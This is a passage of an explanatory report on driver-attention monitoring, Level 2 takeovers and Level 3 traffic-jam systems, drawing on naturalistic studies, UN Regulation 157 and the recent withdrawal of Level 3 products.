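A car cannot measure attention directly, so it relies on signs such as hands on the wheel or eyes on the road. The torque sensor in a typical hands-on system can miss a hand resting on the wheel without turning it, and it cannot detect whether the driver is looking at the road. A capacitive sensor detects touch without steering force. A camera can track the driver's head or eyes, but one that tracks only the head may miss a driver who lowers only their eyes.

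If the car detects no sign of attention for long enough, it issues an alert. The first alert is usually mild, to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. The alert then becomes more noticeable, often by adding sound or vibration, because a driver looking at a phone may not see an icon. Some cars finally slow down and lock the driver out of the system for a certain time or for the rest of the trip.

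Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot:

| Stage | On the screen | Sound | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, flashing blue light | None | Keeps driving |
| 2 | Small red hands, faster flashing | One short tone | Keeps driving |
| 3 | Small red hands, faster flashing | Two short tones | Keeps driving |
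| 4 | Large red hands | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out for the rest of the trip |

The first stage lasted up to about 15 s and the second up to about 10 s, though the car sometimes skipped stages. Drivers could stop the sequence by turning the steering wheel slightly or moving a scroll wheel on it. Autopilot did not use the car's cabin camera to monitor drivers at the time.

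In a slow queue, even a car that monitors the driver's gaze may prompt the driver to look back at the road too late. UNECE's rules allow 5 s before the prompt, but in the example at 18 km/h the collision happens after 2.8 s. Below 10 km/h, the 5 s deadline does not apply. In these conditions, the driver depends on the system or automatic emergency braking to stop the car.

### What drivers learn from the alerts

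Mueller and colleagues recorded 14 people with no previous experience of Level 2 who used the Tesla for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles (19,571 km) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that stopped at stage 1, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of stage 1 alerts | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
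| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers learned to respond before the alerts became disruptive, but they also triggered more alerts. In the periods around stage 1 alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, as did the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display. After an alert stopped, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

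Some drivers found ways to stop or prevent alerts without paying attention. In 126 cases, they stopped an alert by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Some Tesla users interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues described hanging weights on the wheel. Cooper and colleagues saw drivers receive several warnings a minute and dismiss each with light pressure on the wheel or a quick look at the road.

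The sensor also gave false alarms. In about half of the stage 1 alerts with clear video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, as required. These false alarms may teach drivers that an alert means "move the wheel" and has little to do with the traffic.

The alert can also draw the driver's eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time before a stage 1 alert and 56% during it, mostly because they looked at the central screen where the message appeared. Their gaze largely returned to the road afterwards. In a dense queue, a message higher up, closer to the driver's line of sight, might distract drivers less.

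Lockouts became rarer over the month, but 12 of the 16 involved one person, so the decline mainly reflects how that driver changed. The threat of losing the system may have discouraged long lapses, though the study had no comparison group without alerts.

It remains uncertain whether monitoring reduces long glances away from the road. Fewer alerts escalated, but Mueller and colleagues measured the share of time that drivers looked away near an alert, not the length of each glance. A driver could respond promptly to every alert and still take long looks at a phone between alerts. Gaze cameras track where drivers look more directly, but only one of Cooper and colleagues' 30 drivers had a car that used one, so their study could not compare the two methods.

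### The dispute over texting in a Tesla

On 4 December 2025, a Tesla driver on X asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether people could text while using version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The driver had noticed that they could look at a phone "for an extended period of time", according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving*. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Fortune confirmed the exchange in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025). A month earlier, Musk had told shareholders that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and that Tesla expected to allow texting soon.

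Even with the relaxed alerts, texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state; Rogelberg gives Montana as the exception. About half of states ban any use of a handheld phone at the wheel. In its Model Y manual, Tesla told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot. The driver also remains responsible for the car when Full Self-Driving is on, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Tesla's terms still required drivers to watch the road in November 2026 (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, 2026).

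*Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?* reports Musk's argument that many people text at the wheel anyway, so it is better for them to do so with the system on. It also reports Tesla's statement that cars with its Full Self-Driving features have seven times fewer major collisions, but that comparison concerns a system that required drivers to watch the road. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS, who led the study of Tesla's alerts, told Fortune that encouraging drivers to multitask would make existing safety assessments inapplicable, because those assessments assume an engaged driver.

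The argument also depends on whether permission leads people to text more. Suppose, as an invented example, that attentive driving has a risk of 1 with or without the system, while texting has a risk of 6 without it and 3 with it. Someone who texts 10% of the time has an average risk of 1.5 without the system and 1.2 with it, so Musk would be right about that driver. If the same person starts texting 30% of the time because the car allows it, the average risk with the system rises to 1.6, and the driver is less safe than without it.

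Musk did not explain which traffic conditions would make texting acceptable. Texting in a slow queue can be risky, because the short gaps between cars can leave a driver less time to react than on an open motorway. Traffic can also change while the driver is typing or reading a message, and the driver may not notice.

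## Taking back control while the gap is closing

When drivers using Level 2 assistance notice trouble ahead, they usually take over without a takeover request. By then the gap to the car ahead is often shrinking, and it keeps shrinking until the driver has slowed to the other car's speed. Gaps in this section are radar distances, so they run roughly from bumper to bumper.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings come from a windscreen device that runs openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips. In the rest, the car's factory system drove and the device only recorded. Each 20-second clip is centred on the moment the assistance switched off and combines road video with speed, pedal, steering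 and radar data.

Many of these takeovers were unrelated to a closing gap. For example, a driver who wants to turn at a junction has to take over, however well the system is working. Software flagged likely manoeuvres, and reviewers then checked the video and signals.

| What happened around the takeover | Clips |
|---|---|
| Driver stayed in lane or kept following | 6,329 |
| Driver turned | 4,192 |
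| Driver stopped for a light or sign | 3,090 |
| Driver changed lane | 2,581 |
| Unclear or unusual | 254 |

Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers of the first kind, after confirming each by hand. When the team labelled 325 clips a second time, 79.4% of the labels matched, so a fair number of cases are debatable. The filter also keeps motorway queues but drops many of those on city streets, because it counts crawling behind another car as following, but not slowing towards a red light.

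Not all of the remaining takeovers happened in jams either. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier description of the dataset, reports that before any filtering, the median speed at takeover was 53.3 km/h and only 3.6% of cars were at a standstill. A car doing 53 km/h could be in heavy motorway traffic or on a quiet suburban road.

The contributors were four experienced drivers and people recruited through online forums and user groups. Ten drivers supplied 40.4% of the clips in that earlier version. People who fit an extra driver-assistance device to their car are mostly enthusiasts. They may know the limits of these systems better than other owners, or may let the system carry on for longer.

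### What the driver sees

As a car gets closer to the one ahead, the image of that car grows in the driver's eye. Researchers call this looming. A car of width W at distance s fills a visual angle of about W ÷ s. If the gap closes at speed c, the angle grows at a rate of W × c ÷ s². Dividing the growth by the angle cancels the width:

looming = closing speed ÷ gap

Looming is the rate at which the image of the car ahead grows, relative to its current size. It equals 1 divided by the time to collision (TTC). A driver 30 m behind a car and closing at 10 m/s sees looming of 0.33 per second, which corresponds to a TTC of 3 s. The driver can perceive looming without knowing the gap or either car's speed.

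Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, studied how drivers respond to looming in 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. Drivers usually started braking within a second of seeing looming of 0.2 per second, which corresponds to a time to collision of about 5 s. In 142 cases, the driver looked back at the road when looming was already above that level. In all but one of these, the driver started braking within a second, after 0.42 s on average. Timing varied more among 122 drivers who had been watching the road. Of these, 80 started braking within a second after looming reached the threshold, 20 braked before it and 22 took longer.

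A driver who looks up from a phone may therefore brake promptly and still crash, because too little of the gap is left. These were emergencies in general traffic, though, not takeovers from Level 2. Drivers using assistance mostly take over much sooner. In the clips where the car was clearly closing on another, Wang and colleagues found a median TTC of 14.9 s at takeover, equivalent to looming of about 0.07 per second.

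To study why drivers step in during some approaches but not others, Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, and used it to simulate what a person would have done in the preceding second of assisted driving. They applied it to 1,887 approaches, 308 of which ended with the assistance switching off within 3 s. When actual looming was 0.01 per second higher than in the simulation, the odds of a switch-off in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher, after adjusting for speed and current looming.

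This fits the idea that drivers take over when the system brakes later than they would. However, the extra measure added little to the prediction. The statistical model ranked a moment just before a switch-off above another moment 76.5% of the time with the measure and 75.6% without it.

### The pedal comes first

In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 s. Wang and Zhou left the accelerator out of this comparison because pressing it temporarily overrides the assistance in some cars and disengages it in others.

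The order reflects the car's controls more than the driver, since braking normally switches the system off. Many of the recordings are also too coarse to measure a lead of 0.08 s. In the earlier version of the dataset, 61.7% of clips had signals logged ten times a second, so their readings were 0.1 s apart.

The result still matters for measuring takeovers, because the moment of disengagement is neither when the driver noticed the problem nor when they responded. The clips show the road but not the driver's face, so they cannot show whether the driver had been watching the gap for 10 s or had just looked up.

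### Why time to collision keeps falling

Wang and Zhou found 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision (TTC) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers that involved braking, the average TTC was lowest about 1.2 s after disengagement.

Much of the further fall in TTC after disengagement is arithmetic, so it does not by itself show that taking over makes things worse. If a car closes on the one ahead at a constant speed, its TTC falls by one second every second, so the lowest value before disengagement is the last one, and the next reading is lower still. The typical driver had begun to brake less than a tenth of a second before disengagement, so most cars were bound to lose some more TTC before the braking took effect.

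The condition for recovery comes from differentiating TTC. The gap shrinks at the closing speed. The closing speed shrinks at the relative deceleration, meaning how much harder the following car is braking than the one ahead. This gives:

rate of change of TTC = −1 + (gap × relative deceleration) ÷ closing speed²

The −1 term is the one second of TTC lost each second as the gap shrinks, and the other term is the TTC that braking adds back. TTC rises only when relative deceleration exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. Avoiding contact takes half that deceleration, according to the braking rule in the section on stop-and-go waves. With a 30 m gap closing at 10 m/s, TTC rises immediately if relative deceleration is above 3.3 m/s², while 1.7 m/s² is enough to avoid contact.

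The table follows that example for three levels of steady braking, all starting from a TTC of 3 s.

| Relative deceleration | TTC after 1 s | Lowest TTC | Closing stops after | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m/s² | 2.5 s | 0.8 s, after 5.1 s | 5.9 s | 0.6 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 2.8 s | 2.8 s, after 1.2 s | 4.0 s | 10 m |
| 4.0 m/s² | 3.7 s | 3.0 s, at the start | 2.5 s | 17.5 m |

In the middle row, TTC reaches its minimum after 1.2 s even though the driver brakes instantly and with constant pressure. The recordings gave the same figure by coincidence, but the match shows why 1.2 s should not be read as a reaction time. The recorded figure is also the minimum of an average curve, and individual takeovers reached their minimums at different moments.

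The first row shows the opposite problem. TTC falls below 1 s, which most researchers would count as a serious conflict, although the driver is already braking hard enough to stop 0.6 m short of the other car, provided nothing changes.

In a jam, the car ahead is often still braking. If it slows at 2 m/s² in the same example, the driver behind must brake hard, at 5.3 m/s², to make TTC rise. Low speeds reduce the braking needed. A car 9 m behind another and closing at 3 m/s also has a TTC of 3 s, but it needs to brake at only 1 m/s² to make TTC rise if the car ahead keeps a steady speed.

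These findings do not establish whether the driver was right to take over, because the recordings cannot show what the system would have done if left on. Wang and Zhou also did not compare the 78.5% with a figure for the same people approaching slower cars without assistance. An unassisted driver who starts to brake while closing on another car would also lose some TTC at first.

### Braking until the closing stops

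Drivers braked harder when they were closing on the car ahead faster (rank correlation with peak deceleration 0.61) and when the time to collision was shorter (−0.50). Peak braking was generally stronger than the minimum needed to avoid contact if the car ahead kept its speed.

The model that Wang and Zhou fitted to 822 of these takeovers can be written as:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

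Speed is in m/s, the gap in metres and braking in m/s². For a driver doing 15 m/s (54 km/h), 30 m behind a car doing 5 m/s, the formula gives braking of 3.8 m/s², above the 3.3 m/s² at which TTC begins to increase. The braking starts after a delay of 0.34 s, which includes the car's response and signal processing, and then takes a moment to build.

The model was tested on drivers it had not been fitted to. Its typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 m when it was given the actual motion of the car ahead, and 1.84 m when it also had to predict that motion. The model describes average behaviour well, but an error of that size matters when the remaining gap is under a metre.

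Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as resolved once the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the car had stopped closing on the one ahead, for at least a second. They estimate that half of the 2,031 closing cases were resolved within about 2.1 s and 75.5% within 5 s. They observed a resolution directly in only 1,021 cases. In another 772, the device lost track of the car ahead, and the estimate assumes that these cases would have been resolved at the same rate as the rest. Some of those cars may have changed lane, which would have ended the conflict, while in other cases the tracking may have failed. Of 994 cases in which the device tracked the same car for the full five seconds, 764 (77%) were resolved.

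The researchers suggest that collision-avoidance systems should keep checking the gap during these seconds. Braking shows that the driver is responding, but it may still be too weak. Some cars already have brake support that adds force in such cases. Wang and Zhou caution against using falling TTC alone to trigger it, since TTC can fall while the driver has the situation under control.

### The 749 safety-critical cases

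Wang and Zhou screened 5,781 takeovers in which the car was moving faster than 3 m/s (11 km/h) to find the more dangerous ones. A takeover qualified if it met any of nine criteria, such as a time to collision below 2 s, braking harder than 5 m/s² or a drift of more than 0.85 m from the middle of the lane. Reviewers then labelled what they saw in 749 cases, and could give a case several labels.

| Situation | Cases | Share |
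|---|---|---|
| Closing rapidly on a car ahead | 323 | 43.1% |
| Sharp bend | 122 | 16.3% |
| Large or very close vehicle alongside | 107 | 14.3% |
| Sudden cut-in | 82 | 10.9% |
| Lanes merging, splitting or changing | 69 | 9.2% |
| Lane markings hard to see | 58 | 7.7% |
| Oncoming traffic | 29 | 3.9% |
| Car swaying in its lane | 20 | 2.7% |
| Warning sign or similar | 16 | 2.1% |
| Bump or disturbed road surface | 14 | 1.9% |
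| Other | 30 | 4.0% |

In the rapid-closing cases, the lowest time to collision after takeover had a median of 2.5 s and fell below 2 s in 40% of them. Half of the drivers braked at 3.3 m/s² or more, and 17% at more than 5 m/s².

In 97 of the 323 cases, the car visible in the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared late or did not match. These cases are the most worrying because a system that has not registered the car ahead will not brake for it. But the recordings do not show which car the factory system had selected to follow, so the mismatch may lie in the recording rather than in the system that was driving.

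The shares depend heavily on how the takeovers were screened. The criterion for drifting from the middle of the lane selected more takeovers than any other, which helps explain why bends and lane markings feature so often. Wang and colleagues had earlier selected 285 cases using only a TTC below 3 s or a headway below 0.8 s, and attributed 78.2% of them to other traffic. The minimum speed of 11 km/h also excluded the slowest part of any jam. Some of the criteria select the most extreme 2% of takeovers by design, so the figure of 749 does not measure how often assistance leads to danger.

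An AI model that interprets images searched video of the 285 cases for early warnings. In 59.3% of them, it found a useful cue, such as brake lights, at least 3 s before the driver stepped in. An earlier alert might have helped some of these drivers. But brake lights come on constantly in a jam, and the researchers did not count how often the same cues appeared when nothing went wrong.

### Drivers of Super Cruise and Autopilot

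A smaller naturalistic study, *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023), gives a better idea of what drivers do in slow traffic. It uses 739 takeovers from recordings of 16 men, half driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise, a hands-off Level 2 system, and half driving Teslas with Autopilot. A computer program grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the following 10 seconds.

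| Type of takeover | Super Cruise | Autopilot | Mean speed at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change in speed or steering | 143 | 324 | 101 / 102 km/h |
| Braking | 52 | 119 | 93 / 83 km/h |
| Accelerating | 12 | 42 | 39 / 42 km/h |
| "Evasive" (braking and steering) | 7 | 25 | 20 / 29 km/h |
| Swerving right | none | 14 | 22 km/h |

Both studies suggest that most takeovers are not emergencies. In the largest group of takeovers, the car carried on much as before. Drivers who braked often had an exit coming up or slow traffic ahead. Where there was no exit, Super Cruise drivers who had braked reached an average minimum speed of 29 km/h within the next minute, compared with 71 km/h after the uneventful takeovers. Many had probably seen the queue and chosen to slow down themselves before the gap became critical.

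The last three types, about 100 takeovers in all, happened at low speed and close to other vehicles. Some were less dramatic than their names suggest. In the "evasive" group, for example, Super Cruise drivers turned the steering wheel by only about 11° at 20 km/h.

Drivers accelerated after more than half of these low-speed takeovers. In the takeovers from Super Cruise, the system had first slowed the car by an average of 18 km/h, and Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers disagreed with the braking. Similarly, rush-hour drivers in Munich often pressed the accelerator while ACC was slowing the car. Such drivers take over because the car ahead is pulling away or the system has left too much room, so Wang and Zhou's cases, in which the gap was closing, are of little use for understanding them.

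Yang and colleagues inferred the reasons for takeovers from the traffic, and their Super Cruise group had only 12 accelerating takeovers, so one driver's habits could strongly affect the results. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked the drivers. Seventeen Porsche employees recorded spoken explanations after taking over on their commutes, giving 3,335 labelled interventions. The most common reason was that they preferred to drive differently from the system, even though it was working as designed. That system controlled only speed, and the researchers favoured rural routes, so the proportions may differ for Level 2 drivers in a jam.

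## Jam systems that let the driver look away

Unlike the Level 2 systems in the previous section, which relied on drivers to notice problems, a Level 3 system has to detect its own limits, prompt the driver to take over, and keep driving until the driver does. The first approved Level 3 systems worked only in motorway jams. Gaps in this section are measured from bumper to bumper.

### Why the motorway jam came first

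The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The original text, in force since 22 January 2021 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, limited them to 60 km/h. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so they should not meet oncoming or crossing traffic.

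Low speed also makes automated driving easier. A car braking at 5 m/s², the most the rules allow outside an emergency, needs 28 m to stop from 60 km/h but 130 m from 130 km/h, so at the lower speed its sensors don't have to recognise obstacles as far ahead. In a jam there is nearly always a car in front, which shows that the lane is passable at least that far. And if the driver never responds, stopping in the lane is less dangerous in slow traffic than in fast traffic.

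### From the takeover request to a full stop

While a Level 3 system is on, it has to handle every situation, including its own failures. The UN rules require a following gap of at least 6.7 m (1.2 s) at 20 km/h and 26.7 m (1.6 s) at 60 km/h. AAA's test drivers chose very short gaps in their Level 2 cars to discourage cut-ins, but these minimums prevent drivers from doing that with a Level 3 system.

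The driver may look away but must stay in the seat, belted and able to respond. The car checks for signs such as blinking or deliberate movement. If it has not confirmed at least two of them in the past 30 s, it warns the driver. If the warning continues for 15 s, it issues a takeover request.

For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as the driver's exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The rules then set this sequence:

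| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the request more insistent and, if moving, adds a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to stop if the driver has not responded, with hazard lights on and braking normally limited to 4 m/s² |
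| After stopping | Stays put until the driver moves it, and keeps the system off until the next engine start |

At 60 km/h, a car with an unresponsive driver covers 167 m in the first 10 s and another 35 m while braking at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the total is about 520 m. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately instead of waiting 10 s.

The driver can take over by holding the wheel while steering, braking or accelerating. During a takeover request, holding the wheel is enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. The car may also have a button for taking over, protected against accidental presses. Once the driver has taken over, the car must not switch automatically to ACC or Level 2, so the driver goes straight from doing none of the driving to doing all of it. Emergency braking stays available.

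Since January 2023, the rules have allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, a system must be able to change lanes while bringing the car to a stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

### Products launched and withdrawn

Honda introduced its system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot, which at first worked at up to 60 km/h on certain stretches of German motorway. Mercedes-Benz later raised the limit to 95 km/h, though it told Carscoops that the increase applied only in Germany. BMW announced Personal Pilot L3 in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) and launched it in Germany in 2024.

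| System | Where | Top speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany | 95 km/h | Dropped from the 2026 S-Class facelift |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | United States | 60 km/h | Paused in January 2026 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany | 60 km/h | Dropped from the 2026 7 Series facelift |
| Changan Deepal SL03 | Chongqing | 50 km/h | Conditional approval, December 2025 |
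| Arcfox Alpha S | Beijing | 80 km/h | Conditional approval, December 2025 |

In February 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* listed the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and electric EQS as the only cars with Level 3 in Germany. BMW confirmed in March that the new 7 Series would not have it. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had paused the Drive Pilot programme, including in the United States, where it had offered the system since late 2023.

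The reported reasons are mainly commercial. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes a shared view that the technology costs too much for the few situations in which it works. BMW's system did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3 °C, and cost €5,110 in Germany, according to BMWBLOG. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also mentions changes among suppliers as a reason for Mercedes. Both companies are concentrating on Level 2 for now, but Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the company is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

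China approved its first two Level 3 models on 15 December 2025. The permitted roads include Chongqing's inner ring expressway and the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport, according to China Daily's *China grants first ever L3 autonomous driving approvals*. The approvals cover far fewer roads than the German systems did. Both models may use Level 3 only in congested traffic and without changing lanes, according to Yicai's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*. On 23 December, Beijing issued its first Level 3 number plates to three Arcfox cars (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates*, 2025).

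### Other activities and sleep

Few Level 3 cars are on the road, so most evidence about their drivers comes from experiments. L3Pilot, a European research project, ran several in a simulator, a Wizard of Oz car and test cars on real roads to study how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Metz, Wörle and colleagues report in *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* that people got used to the systems and came to trust them.

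That trust can lead drivers to consider sleeping while the system drives. In the simulator study *Misuse or abuse of automation?* (Wörle and Metz, 2023), 30 people used a Level 3 motorway system for six drives of 30 to 90 minutes each. They could do other things as long as they stayed able to take over. After the first drive, 17 of them indicated that they might sleep, at least very occasionally, if they owned such a car. The table compares the medians of the two groups.

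| | First drive: would never sleep / might sleep | Sixth drive: would never sleep / might sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Time on other activities | 62% / 89% | 87% / 93% |
| Time looking at the windscreen | 34% / 19% | 20% / 11% |

The more cautious group had nearly caught up with the other by the sixth drive.

Sleeping was against the rules, yet recordings of brain activity showed that 14 of the 30 participants slept at least once during two drives designed to be dull. For one of these drives, participants started at 6 a.m. after no more than four hours of sleep. Misunderstanding the rules explains little of this, since 11 of the 17 who might sleep knew it was forbidden, three were unsure and only three thought it was allowed.

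In the drive after the short night, 13 of 28 people were asleep when heavy rain triggered a takeover request. Observers recorded driving errors by five of these 13, compared with 11 of the 15 who were awake. This doesn't mean that a nap helps. Eleven of the 13 sleepers came from the group willing to sleep, and Wörle and Metz suggest that people may differ in how badly waking up affects them. The situation was also undemanding, and everyone had 15 s to respond. In the researchers' earlier experiments, waking from stable sleep considerably impaired takeovers.

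Sleeping also feels safer in a simulator than on a road, and these drives had little traffic. In a car approved under the UN rules, monitoring should eventually detect a sleeping driver, but the rules allow 30 s without signs of an available driver, then 15 s of warning and at least 10 s of takeover request before the car begins to stop.

### How long drivers take to respond

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues found average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with an overall mean of 2.72 s. When a system gives drivers a fixed time to take over, the slowest drivers matter most, and their times are hard to infer from a mean of averages.

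*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports an L3Pilot experiment with 17 Volvo employees on a test track. They used a Wizard of Oz car, in which a person simulated a traffic jam system that worked below 70 km/h. Participants played a game on a tablet until a tone, a tug on the seat belt and a message prompted them to take over. To do so, they had to press two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 s.

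| | After 4.5 min of automation | After 14 min |
|---|---|---|
| Mean takeover time | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Standard deviation | 0.67 s | 1.18 s |
| Time by which 95% would have taken over (estimate) | 4.1 s | 5.7 s |
| Drivers whose first attempt failed | 0 | 4 |

The estimates are rough because they come from only 17 drivers. They also assume that response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver once took longer than the 6 s that the system allowed.

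The four failed attempts came from drivers who released the buttons too soon. Without these drivers, the mean after 14 minutes falls to 3.12 s, so much of the apparent effect of longer automation probably comes from the controls. A car that let drivers take over by steering or braking might have avoided the problem.

Most participants had looked up and had their hands on the wheel within about 2 s, but understanding the traffic can take much longer. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a review published by the UK government, gives response times of 3 to 20 s when discussing how long drivers need to become sufficiently aware of their surroundings. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites a road study in which drivers took at least 15 s to look ahead as much as in normal manual driving.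 It also cites studies in which people responded faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. Ten seconds is therefore enough for nearly any alert driver to take the wheel, but perhaps not to understand what the surrounding cars are doing.

### A quick response is not always a good one

A driver who takes 5 s to press the takeover button may still drive better than one who presses it at once. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) examined how quickly drivers responded separately from how well they then drove. After half an hour on a test track, 48 drivers followed a car that swerved to reveal a stationary dummy car 3 s ahead. One group had been using ACC, and the other two had been using simulated Level 3 automation and received a takeover request either 9 or 18 s before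 they would reach the dummy.

Both Level 3 groups took similar times to look up, grip the wheel and switch the system off. But the group with the earlier request braked earlier, sometimes before the dummy was visible. Drivers using ACC braked or steered slightly sooner than the group with the later request, and nobody crashed.

In an earlier experiment by Victor and colleagues, about a third of drivers crashed in the same situation. They were supervising a nearly perfect Level 2 system that gave no warning, and some had expected it to avoid the obstacle. The contrast is good evidence that a clear, early request to take over works better than expecting drivers to notice a rare failure. This evidence supports Level 3 only where the system detects early enough that it needs help, because a sensor that misses the stationary car cannot trigger a request.

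In many simulator experiments, drivers have a harder task because the request and the obstacle appear together, about 7 s before a collision. In one such experiment, by Gold and colleagues, drivers had 5 or 7 s to respond. They steered late, left their lane, or accelerated and braked two to three times as hard as in manual driving. They had to put their hands back on the wheel and deal with the obstacle in the same few seconds, whereas the drivers on the track could do one after the other.

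*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites a study by Agrawal and Peeta in which drivers' awareness of the traffic before a takeover request had no significant effect on collision risk or on how smoothly they drove. Mental stress made both worse.

### Takeovers in denser traffic

Drivers generally take longer to take back control when there is traffic around them, according to the model in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021). They have more vehicles to check before deciding whether to brake, accelerate or change lane.

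Traffic also affects the quality of the takeover. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers gave drivers doing memory tasks of varying difficulty 7 s to take over, with 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre around them. Traffic density consistently and strongly affected how drivers experienced the takeover and measures of their driving, such as the minimum time to collision and how hard they braked. The researchers conclude that the time allowed should depend on the situation and the driver.

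However, 20 vehicles per kilometre is much lighter traffic than a jam. Even if all of them shared one lane, each would have 50 m of road, compared with about 7 m in a stopped queue of human-driven cars. The Munich study of ACC counted traffic as dense only above 22 vehicles per kilometre of lane. Experiments like this one show what happens as an open road gets busier. In a jam, drivers have far more vehicles to check but speeds are much lower, so the effect could be larger or smaller than the trend suggests.

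### When the jam dissolves

The handover is hardest when the queue speeds up beyond the system's limit. Suppose a car is travelling at the system's 60 km/h limit, with the minimum gap of 26.7 m, when the traffic around it starts to accelerate at 1 m/s². The system immediately issues a takeover request and keeps the car at 60 km/h.

| Time after the request | Speed of surrounding traffic | Gap to the car ahead |
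|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | 73 km/h | 33 m |
| 6 s | 82 km/h | 45 m |
| 10 s | 96 km/h | 77 m |

The car ahead is pulling away, so the danger comes from behind and from the next lane. Drivers behind expect the automated car to speed up with the rest, and others may cut into the growing gap. The person taking over has to check the mirrors, find the accelerator and match the rising speed of traffic. If nobody takes over, the car starts braking after 10 s and could be stationary in its lane 4 s later, when the surrounding traffic would be doing about 110 km/h. A car that can reach the hard shoulder avoids the worst of this danger, but the UN rules don't require that ability from systems limited to 60 km/h.

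The jam-system experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues comes closest to testing this moment. The system handed control back to the driver because the car ahead was speeding up to 70 km/h. That car then changed lanes, revealing a row of cones, like those at roadworks, which participants had to steer through.

| | Manual driving | After 4.5 min of automation | After 14 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the cones when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
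| Top speed | 64.7 km/h | 68.1 km/h | 68.0 km/h |
| Peak forward acceleration | 0.85 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

Nobody crashed, and drivers began steering slightly earlier after automation than in manual driving. But the car seems to have slowed a little after the handover, perhaps while drivers were finding the accelerator, and they then accelerated harder to catch up. On a busy motorway, the car would be slowing just as the cars behind were speeding up.

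The handover would probably be harder in traffic than these results suggest. The robot-driven car ahead was the only other vehicle on the track, and participants had already practised driving through the cones. Everyone also did the manual run first, so the earlier steering may reflect more practice. But the researchers had told participants to follow closely to keep out imaginary cars, which may explain some of the harder acceleration.

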